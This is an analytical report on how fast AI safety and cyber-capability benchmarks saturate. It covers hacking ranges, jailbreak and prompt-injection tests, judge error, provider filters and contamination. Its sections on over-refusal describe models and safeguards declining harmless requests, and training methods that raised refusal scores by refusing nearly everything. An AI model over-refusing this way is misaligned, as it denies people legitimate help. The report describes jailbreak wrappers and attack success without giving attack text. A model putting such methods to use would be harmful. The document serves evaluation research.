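The usual hacking test is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the solver must find and return a short piece of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately weakened computer system. A simple program can therefore check the answer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four difficulty levels in the institute's own set of short tasks, from "technical non-expert" to an expert level that typically requires ten years of experience.

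Models solved the easier of these levels first. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every leading model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

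The same order appears across test formats. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., October 2025) found that leading models scored about 70% on questions about security but succeeded only 20% to 40% of the time in contests where they had to attack and defend at once. The team calls the 70% saturation, though a plateau that far below the maximum is closer to stagnation. High scores on the questions did not imply an ability to act on the knowledge. The biology trial found the same gap between text and laboratory.

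AISI responded by building cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that a range should resemble the systems of interest, measure effects other than finding hidden text, and be complex enough that a model has to backtrack and reuse what it discovered elsewhere. The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

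AISI publicly introduced both ranges in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led on The Last Ones with an average of 16 steps. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. Counting steps extended the range's useful life by distinguishing between weaker models that had never finished it. AISI warned in the same post that environments without defences would soon fail to separate the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

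The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 completed runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

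Zero Energy still separated the generations of models, but only into those that never solved it and those that always did. Among the two that solved it, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Time and cost can therefore still distinguish models after the pass rate has reached its maximum. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, by the 95% Wilson interval.

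How much danger the result establishes depends on how the range differs from a real company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several differences: no security team was watching, the network was smaller than most, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. On the other hand, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. AISI considers the runs good evidence for one part of OpenAI's highest threshold, the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target. The runs provide no evidence about how the models would perform against a network whose defenders respond.

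Tests of single flaws have become saturated almost as fast. In ExploitBench, models try to develop attacks from 41 known flaws in one browser component. It came out between April and June 2026, and by September 1 Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Because of concerns about contamination, the company built a replacement from 20 flaws that became public between June and August. On this set, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit and the two figures may count success differently, so the fall from 100% doesn't measure contamination. But better models can still score higher on the replacement.

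### How near-ceiling tests hid the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, describing a leap in hacking skills and limiting access to selected partners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and seemed just as good. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6%. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten, while neither completed Cooling Tower. Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, particularly because no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5.

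These samples are too small to show that the models perform equally well, and large differences could have gone unnoticed. With ten attempts per model, the gap between two and three completions has a standard error of about 19 percentage points. The expert level also has few tasks, with only eight in the 70-task version of the set that AISI uses for historical comparisons.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) traces the confusion to two causes. First, some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Second, scores on many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were already near the maximum, so the stronger version had little room to score higher.

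Some benchmarks contain impossible or unclear items that put the highest achievable score well below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the items in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known software flaws, have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw. In ExploitGym, another benchmark, only 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws allow the full attack that counts as success.

Scores on AISI's tasks are also crowded near the maximum. Under AISI's usual limit on how much text a model may process, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI could then no longer use these tasks to tell which model was stronger.

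Epoch AI merged about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale, including newer tests on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still had room to improve. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and a set of flawed financial contracts, while CyberGym and Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level puzzles, could measure almost no further improvement.

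The size of the gap is uncertain because the 90% intervals overlap, running from 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and from 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Results on AISI's cyber ranges are also inconclusive on their own. In its later tests, the stronger version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 never did. If the models were equally capable, chance would produce a difference like this in about one comparison in five. The evidence for a real gap comes from several unsaturated tests that agree on which model is stronger, together with Anthropic's own comparisons on real software.

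That case covers only turning a known flaw into an attack. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding unknown flaws in source code, so it had to use indirect evidence. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations rose to 262% above their 2025 average in May 2026, after companies began using Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Without an adequate test, it remained unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding unknown flaws.

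The same pattern appeared a few months later, when one evaluator tested both models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On short tasks in simulated network attack, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94%. On FrontierCyber, which uses current software and hardware without planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, a gap of 23 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. On the short tasks in evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Both scores were far below 100%, so a small gap between scores is not always caused by saturation.

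### Autonomous work and the supply of long tasks

For tests of autonomous work, evaluators often report the length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR made this measure well known with software tasks. In its method, the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An evaluator can estimate *h* precisely only if the model fails some of the longer tasks. If the model passes nearly all of them, horizons of one day and one week fit the results almost equally well.

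In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. It said the interval was this wide because its tasks were nearly saturated, even though it had expanded the task set only the month before.

AISI ran into the same limit with its hacking tasks, for which it uses the stricter standard of 80% success. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. For most tasks, the time is an expert's estimate, not a measurement. Even succeeding on all six tasks is weak evidence, because the Wilson interval for the success rate extends down to 61%, below the 80% required for the horizon.

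AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that recent models would improve further with more. The low limit makes models comparable over time, so the horizon can show a trend. But the limit also understates what models can do, so the horizon would be a poor basis for ruling out a danger.

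The tasks lasted less time than the trend implied. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could reliably complete 16-minute tasks. The 12-hour task is 45 times as long, or about 5.5 doublings. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, models would need about 26 months to close that gap. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking, so the real gap was somewhat smaller. Yet Mythos Preview was passing all the longest tasks by May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release.

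If time horizons double every 4.7 months, adding tasks twice as long extends the collection's useful life by only 4.7 months. AISI calculates from METR's results that horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Longer tasks also take longer to baseline. An expert needs three working days to attempt a 24-hour task once, and a reliable baseline requires several experts.

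### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

The table lists informative lifetimes in order of release, with the end point used in each case. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Benchmark | Release | Best score at release | End point | Reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science, used for biology) | Nov 2023 | 38.8% | human level | within a year | under 12 |
| WMDP, biology part | Mar 2024 | about 82% | score of 80% | at release | 0 |
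| LAB-Bench, laboratory instructions | Jul 2024 | – | close to expert level | Sep 2024 | 2 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Aug 2024 | 17.5% | near ceiling | Apr 2026 or earlier | at most 20 |
| METR's software tasks | Mar 2025 | horizon of about 1 hour | too few hard tasks | Feb 2026 | 11 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Apr 2025 | 43.8% | expert level | at release | 0 |
| CyberGym (software flaws) | Jun 2025 | about 12% | near ceiling | Apr 2026 or earlier | at most 10 |
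| The Last Ones (network) | early 2026 | 16 of 32 steps | first full completion | Apr 2026 | 1–2 |
| Cooling Tower (network) | early 2026 | no completion | first full completion | May 2026 | 2–3 |
| ExploitBench (software flaws) | Apr–Jun 2026 | – | perfect score | by Sep 2026 | 3–5 |
| Zero Energy (network) | late 2026 | 12 of 12 runs | every run solved | at first use | 0 |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". The table supports this, since no benchmark in it lasted two years by the end point shown, and most lasted less than one. Lawrence Chan told Transformer in early 2025 that the rate of saturation was itself increasing, but the evidence for this stronger claim is much weaker.

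Three of the hacking tests have similar end points, and their lifetimes fall from at most 20 months for Cybench to at most 10 for CyberGym and 3 to 5 for ExploitBench. But the end dates for Cybench and CyberGym both come from Epoch AI's remark that Mythos Preview essentially saturated them, so CyberGym would have the shorter lifetime even if progress had been steady, because it was released later. Both tests may also have been saturated earlier. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells automated attack testing, told Axios that it had found public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025.

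Recent benchmarks can appear in such a table only if they ended quickly, which further biases it toward short lifetimes. A test from June 2026 that will last three years has no end date yet. FrontierCyber may be one such test, since neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of its "Elite" challenges. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which consists of long attack scenarios, has been in use since at least November 2025, when Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on it in 2026. A fair estimate would have to include tests still in use and count their lifetimes so far as minimums.

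The zeros in the table have different meanings. WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test were easy for the best models, or hard for people, from the beginning, so their short lifetimes are weak evidence of how fast models improved. Zero Energy's lifetime is better evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, still failed every attempt. But builders partly choose when a benchmark's lifetime starts. If AISI had finished the range in July, its lifetime would have been a few months instead of zero. Builders who publish only the items that current models fail also give their benchmark a lower starting score than builders who publish every item.

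Difficulty labels are an unreliable guide to how long test items will last. Irregular grouped the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

For anyone planning new tests, how long tests last matters more than how their lifetimes are changing. AISI took longer to build Zero Energy than most of the recent hacking tests lasted, and harder tests cost more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal estimated that a single flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, on a market where he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

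## How long refusal and jailbreak tests last

Models approach the maximum score on dangerous-capability tests as they become more capable, but on refusal tests as developers train them to decline requests. Developers can target this training at particular kinds of prompt, so a refusal score can rise without an equal rise in safety.

Every refusal test needs harmful requests and a judge. Many tests also place each request in a wrapper, which is added text or a rewording whose purpose is to defeat the model's safeguards. A prompt of this kind is called a jailbreak. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, begin with an attack method that turns each request into one or more prompts. The judge's verdicts on the responses then give the attack success rate:

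attack success rate = prompts that produced the harmful behavior / all prompts

The pass rate on a refusal test is 100% minus this figure.

### Why requests and wrappers age differently

Tests made of plain requests saturate because the list of things a model should refuse changes slowly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found six categories, including violence and illegal goods, that every usage policy it compared prohibits. Once a model reliably refuses such requests, a new one on the same topic reveals little. The paper's benchmark, StrongREJECT, includes only requests that the latest models from the major providers already refused, so without jailbreak wrappers its 313 requests could not separate those models even at release. This was deliberate, because the benchmark compares wrappers, and a wrapper's effect is visible only if the model refuses the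 plain request.

Jailbreak wrappers become less useful as tests when developers train models against them. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small open model against one automated attack, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against two Llama 2 models. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently. A benchmark containing only the first attack would have greatly overstated the model's safety.

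Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, lose validity in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that scores on one fixed set rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2, 99.8% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for GPT-5.5, which came out about five months after GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.4 scored 69.7% on a similar set with stronger attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 recent models had saturated both sets and the company had stopped using the tests.

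### Five benchmarks since 2023

AdvBench, from 2023, contains 520 harmful requests written by a language model. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Mazeika and colleagues searched the web for answers to 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found them for half, so refusing those requests would have denied an attacker little. About a tenth of the requests in StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues' benchmark, come from AdvBench. Leading models refused all of these by 2024, but Souly and colleagues had selected requests that models refused, so this doesn't give a refusal rate for the whole of AdvBench.

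HarmBench followed in February 2024, with 400 text requests and 110 that include images. Mazeika and colleagues tried 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all the models, so the benchmark had plenty of room to distinguish between models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 19 of 77 models scored at least 95% on the text requests.

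StrongREJECT appeared in the same month as HarmBench. Its judge scores each response from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and any other response gets the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing the harmful answer is. Of the 37 jailbreak wrappers tested, the most effective averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. An attacker who could choose the best wrapper for each request would have reached at least 0.95 on all three models.

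OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported pass rates of 99.5% to 99.9% for GPT-5's reasoning version on a test it calls StrongReject, compared with 93.7% to 98.1% for GPT-4o. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into its own requests and used its own judges, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the 2024 ones, but they do suggest that the known jailbreaks had become much less effective. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, which covers models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also found that most models perform well on StrongREJECT.

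*SORRY-Bench*, released in June 2024, spreads its requests evenly across a detailed list of topics, so no single topic can dominate the score as bomb-making could in AdvBench. This broader coverage delays saturation as long as leading models still answer requests on some topics.

AIR-BENCH 2024 is broader still, with 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) reran the original benchmark on 14 recent models. Among those judged on their own answers, scores ranged from 30% for Mistral Large to 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the gap below 100% may not reflect danger, because the categories include advice in heavily regulated industries, and a developer may want its model to answer many such questions.

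The table gives informative lifetimes for the tests with enough data, using the end points shown.

| Test | Release | End point | Reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | Feb 2024 | leading models refuse every request | at release | 0 |
| StrongREJECT, OpenAI's version with known wrappers | Feb 2024 | a model passes at least 99% in every category | Aug 2025 or earlier | at most 18 |
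| HarmBench, text requests | Feb 2024 | several models pass at least 95% | Sep 2026 or earlier | at most 31 |
| AIR-BENCH 2024 | Jul 2024 | a model passes 95% on its own answers | not by Sep 2026 | more than 26 |

This history is hard to trace further back because judging methods have changed. Early jailbreak papers often counted any answer that was not an explicit refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues tested one such judge, which searches for refusal phrases, against human ratings of 1,361 responses. It overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many prompts in jailbreak wrappers had produced incoherent or useless answers, partly because wrappers that overcome refusals also tend to make models less capable. Some of the apparent fall in attack success since 2023 reflects stricter judges rather than safer models. OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and datasets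 change, so readers should not generally compare scores from different system cards.

### The ceiling depends on which models an evaluator tests

A benchmark can be saturated for the leading models while it still separates others. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2025) ran HarmBench's fixed prompts on ten models. The prompts succeeded only 18.4% of the time on average, but the two models' confidence intervals did not overlap in 34 of the 45 pairs, so the benchmark was still useful for comparing most pairs.

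Recent openly available models also vary widely in how often their answers are judged unsafe. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four of them on Chinese-language safety questions. Its judge marked 11.1% of resolved answers unsafe for Qwen3.5-397B and 28.4% for Kimi-K2.5.

Scores can still differ between models in the same release. On OpenAI's StrongReject test, the faster version of GPT-5 scored between 93.4% and 97.8% across four categories, slightly below GPT-4o in three of them. A developer that reported only the reasoning version's score would make the faster version look better than it is.

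The spread of scores across a whole leaderboard is a poor measure of how informative a benchmark still is, because adding one weak model widens the spread without making the test any better at separating the strongest models. An evaluator should check whether the benchmark separates the models that matter to the decision.

### What fresh attacks still achieve

A high safety score can depend on old prompts. The clearest evidence comes from Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, who kept the HarmBench requests and the models the same but refreshed the prompts. Average attack success on the ten models rose from 18.4% to as much as 81.8%. Putting an older, well-known family of wrappers around the requests raised it only to 27.4%. The low success rate of the fixed prompts was therefore not evidence of general resistance.

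Newer models resist fresh attacks much better, but not completely. In a public competition run by the testing company Gray Swan from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people tried 5.7 million times to defeat current models' safeguards. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On Gray Swan's private tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

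A low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the competition's average success rate of 2.8%, 25 attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one break. At 0.3%, 100 attempts would give a 26% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but some people are more skilled and attackers learn from failures. Only 1,179 of the participants achieved any break, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular person could do.

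Adaptive tests, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses, also show large differences between leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against FAR.AI's attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. A model passes OpenAI's adaptive tests only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt within a given budget.

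Developers have also introduced harder fixed tests. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its standard refusal set had become "relatively saturated" and was no longer useful for detecting small changes. It replaced the set with difficult conversations modelled on real use. Anthropic added harder safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Such replacements leave room for scores to rise again, but they can exaggerate progress. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models would do badly on these prompts even if a new model were no safer in general, because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps show whether Astra's resistance extends beyond its training, but it doesn't remove the bias against older models.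 On a set of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, OpenAI reported refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company built that set in the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts.

Refusal tests can also overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new final responses to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. From these, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 responses in 100,000 would violate its harassment policy. An evaluator would need a random sample of more than 11,000 responses to expect one such failure. A 400-item test of difficult prompts cannot estimate that rate, and neither the test result nor OpenAI's estimate predicts how the model will respond to a determined attacker.

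A saturated refusal test shows only that current models nearly always pass its prompts according to its judge, not that developers have solved the problem of misuse.

### When judge errors exceed the remaining gap

Suppose two models truly pass 97% and 99% of a 400-item test. They fail 12 and 4 items, a difference of eight. A judge that gets 2% of its verdicts wrong will make about eight errors for each model. Almost all of these will be passes marked as failures, because nearly every response is a pass.

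If the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, the expected score is

observed pass rate = *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*

where *s* is the true pass rate and *e* is the judge's error rate. The two models then score about 95.1% and 97.0%. Their order and most of the gap survive, but the scores are less informative:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 97% | 99% |
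| Expected pass rate with a 2% error rate | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Share of recorded failures that are false alarms | 40% | 67% |

With a perfect judge, the 2-point gap is about 2.03 standard errors, just enough for statistical significance. With the imperfect judge, it falls to 1.40. This is the favorable case, because the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If it misjudged none of the weaker model's answers and 2% of the stronger model's, both would score about 97%, and a slightly larger bias would reverse the ranking.

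An error rate of 2% is not pessimistic. StrongREJECT's two automated judges gave average scores of 0.039 and 0.035 to responses that human raters in the study by Souly and colleagues scored as completely harmless. A model that produced only such responses would appear to fall almost 4 points out of 100 short of perfect safety. Most of the older judges tested in the study did worse.

Tests that allow many attempts make this problem worse, because one false alarm can cause a successful defence to be recorded as a failure. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 25 attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that at high budgets its adaptive test requires both the model and the judge to be reliable in every scenario, and expects the results to vary more. Human review of the recorded failures would remove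 false alarms with fairly little work, because a strong model has few recorded failures. Finding missed failures takes more work, because reviewers must check a sample of the many responses that passed.

### A model's refusal and a provider's filter

When a developer offers a model as an online service, the model's own refusals are only one safeguard. A filter may block a prompt before the model processes it, and another may block the response. An outside evaluator often sees only the final result and counts any block as a refusal.

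In *AIR-BENCH Live*, two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 100% because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore don't show how either model would have responded, or that the two are equally safe.

A test of the whole service can show how much protection a member of the public would encounter, including from filters, which are a real safeguard when they work. It cannot show what would happen if the filter failed, if a trusted customer had access without it, or if someone stole the model. To assess those cases, the evaluator needs to test the model alone. OpenAI runs its main refusal and jailbreak tests without system-level safeguards for this reason, so its figures may legitimately differ from those of an outsider who tests the whole service.

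Providers can also change their filters without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biological requests change from day to day, and takes this as evidence that safeguards are changing. A service's score therefore needs a date as well as a model name, and it may stop being accurate long before the test saturates.

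It is hard for outside evaluators to separate the effect of a service's filters from that of its other safeguards. The biology software company LatchBio could not do so for the several providers' services it tested in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. Where a service identifies blocked prompts, evaluators can report these separately and calculate the model's pass rate from the rest, but that rate doesn't show how the model would have responded to the blocked prompts.

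### Checking for over-refusal

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a refusal test but be useless. Over-refusal tests guard against this by measuring how often a model declines harmless requests. XSTest, from 2023, uses safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and includes unsafe requests for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, does the same on a much larger scale with prompts generated by language models.

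Evaluators have to read safety and over-refusal scores together. *CSR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that process both text and images, ranked Qwen3VL-8B first for safety but last for avoiding over-refusal. The paper suggests that the model's high safety score may reflect unwillingness to respond more than an understanding of the danger.

LatchBio found that AI services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine biology requests more often than requests with a hidden risk. Its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* attributes this to safeguards that respond to the wording of a request instead of the underlying biology. Making such safeguards stricter could raise the score on a refusal test whose harmful requests are openly worded, while blocking more legitimate research.

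A model with a low refusal rate can still be safe. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Qwen3.5-397B had the lowest rate of unsafe answers of the four models, although it refused only 53% of the time. A model can respond safely by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous details. OpenAI has trained its models to do this since GPT-5, and now measures whether the response is safe instead of whether the model refused. A judge that rewards only outright refusal would give such a model a lower score, even if its answers didn't help an attacker.

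Over-refusal tests can saturate too, because developers can train models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. If a model scores near 100% on both refusal and over-refusal tests, the evaluator can rule out blanket refusal on those items, but still needs new harmful and harmless requests to find out whether the model can tell them apart elsewhere.

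## Contamination and training to the test

A model may pass a benchmark's items because its training taught it something general, or because its training data contained those items or something close to them. If the model has learned the right response to a share *c* of the items and passes the others at its true rate *s*, its expected score is

observed score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

If a model's true pass rate is 60% and 30% of the items leak, its score would rise to 72%, assuming it passes every leaked item. On a dangerous-capability test, leaked items make a model look more dangerous than it is, so a low score is still evidence that the model lacks the skill. On a refusal test, they make the model look safer than it is, which is the more harmful mistake.

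When models' scores cluster near the maximum on a benchmark, the cause may be contamination rather than mastery. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it.

### From copied items to similar cases

Contamination is most direct when the training data contains exact copies of the test items. A multiple-choice test often leaks with its answer key, but a list of harmful requests contains no responses, so its presence in the training data does not by itself teach a model to refuse. The list becomes less useful as a test when a developer trains the model to decline those requests, because the score then shows only that the model declines them as worded.

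Paraphrased test items in training data are nearly as damaging as exact copies and harder to find. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which training on altered test items, for example with words masked or noise added, raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field. Such scores show little beyond how the model performs on those items.

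Training data can also include items of the same kind as a benchmark's, even if none are identical. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on close duplicates of some of a benchmark's items improved results on the rest. The benchmarks tested programming and reasoning, not safety. After such training, a good score is still evidence that the model can handle new items of this type, but not that it has the wider ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Holding back a random half of the items would not expose the problem, because training on one half raises the score on both.

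A paper or news article can describe a test's scenario, its scoring rule and how earlier models behaved without including any test items. This matters little for a test of laboratory knowledge, since the description doesn't supply the knowledge. It matters more for a behaviour test, because the description reveals which action the evaluators are looking for. The score may then no longer show what the model would do in a situation that nobody has written about.

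Developers can also deliberately train a model on cases similar to those in a test. This can change a score more than an accidental leak would, because the developer chooses both the cases and the desired responses. Whether the score still supports the original conclusion depends on what the model learned from those cases.

### When a developer trains on harmful requests

Suppose a developer trains a model to decline thousands of requests for help with fraud, hacking and weapons. Many will resemble the requests in HarmBench, because both sets cover what usage policies prohibit. This is ordinary safety training, and a developer who avoided it to keep the benchmark uncontaminated would release a more dangerous model. But the model might learn to decline only requests that look like HarmBench's. Neither the developer's intentions nor the HarmBench score can show whether it learned to decline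 harmful requests more generally, so an evaluator has to test it on requests unlike those in the training data.

The most direct experiment on this question is by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from August 2026. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods for small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per method. The agents saw the benchmark scores but never the test items, and a monitor checked their code for benchmark data. Progress was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

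share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

In one experiment, three teams of eight agents tried to make the model Phi-4-mini resist jailbreaks, each team optimizing for a single benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team. These gains barely carried over when Chen and colleagues tested each team's best method on three scores the team had not optimized, including a check for over-refusal. The average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale, with one score rising and two falling. No test items had leaked, but the higher benchmark scores were still not evidence that the models had become more resistant in general.

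Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. On HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless prompts.

Training for several benchmarks at once worked much better. For each of ten problems, including jailbreaks, deception and prompt injection, the agents optimized three to five scores from different benchmarks or from separate parts of one. Models trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on a held-out benchmark in all ten cases. For jailbreaks, the agents optimized scores on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the held-out test was StrongREJECT. The methods also improved results in nearly all comparisons on Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios and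 tests another in conversation. So optimizing for benchmarks can produce real safety gains if the benchmarks are varied enough. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The winning methods did little or no better on the audit than methods near the middle of the agents' leaderboard. Petri rates behavior from 1 to 10, and lower ratings are safer. For deception, the untrained model received 7.5, the mid-leaderboard method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. For prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each problem, so they leave open whether audit results really level off as benchmark scores rise.

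An audit can become a training target. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using Petri as the target. The best result was 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But because Petri was the target, this score is not independent evidence that the model improved elsewhere.

### Methods of detection and their blind spots

The simplest check for contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. The developer then removes or counts the matches. The search misses paraphrases and translations, and outside evaluators usually can't run it because they don't have the training data.

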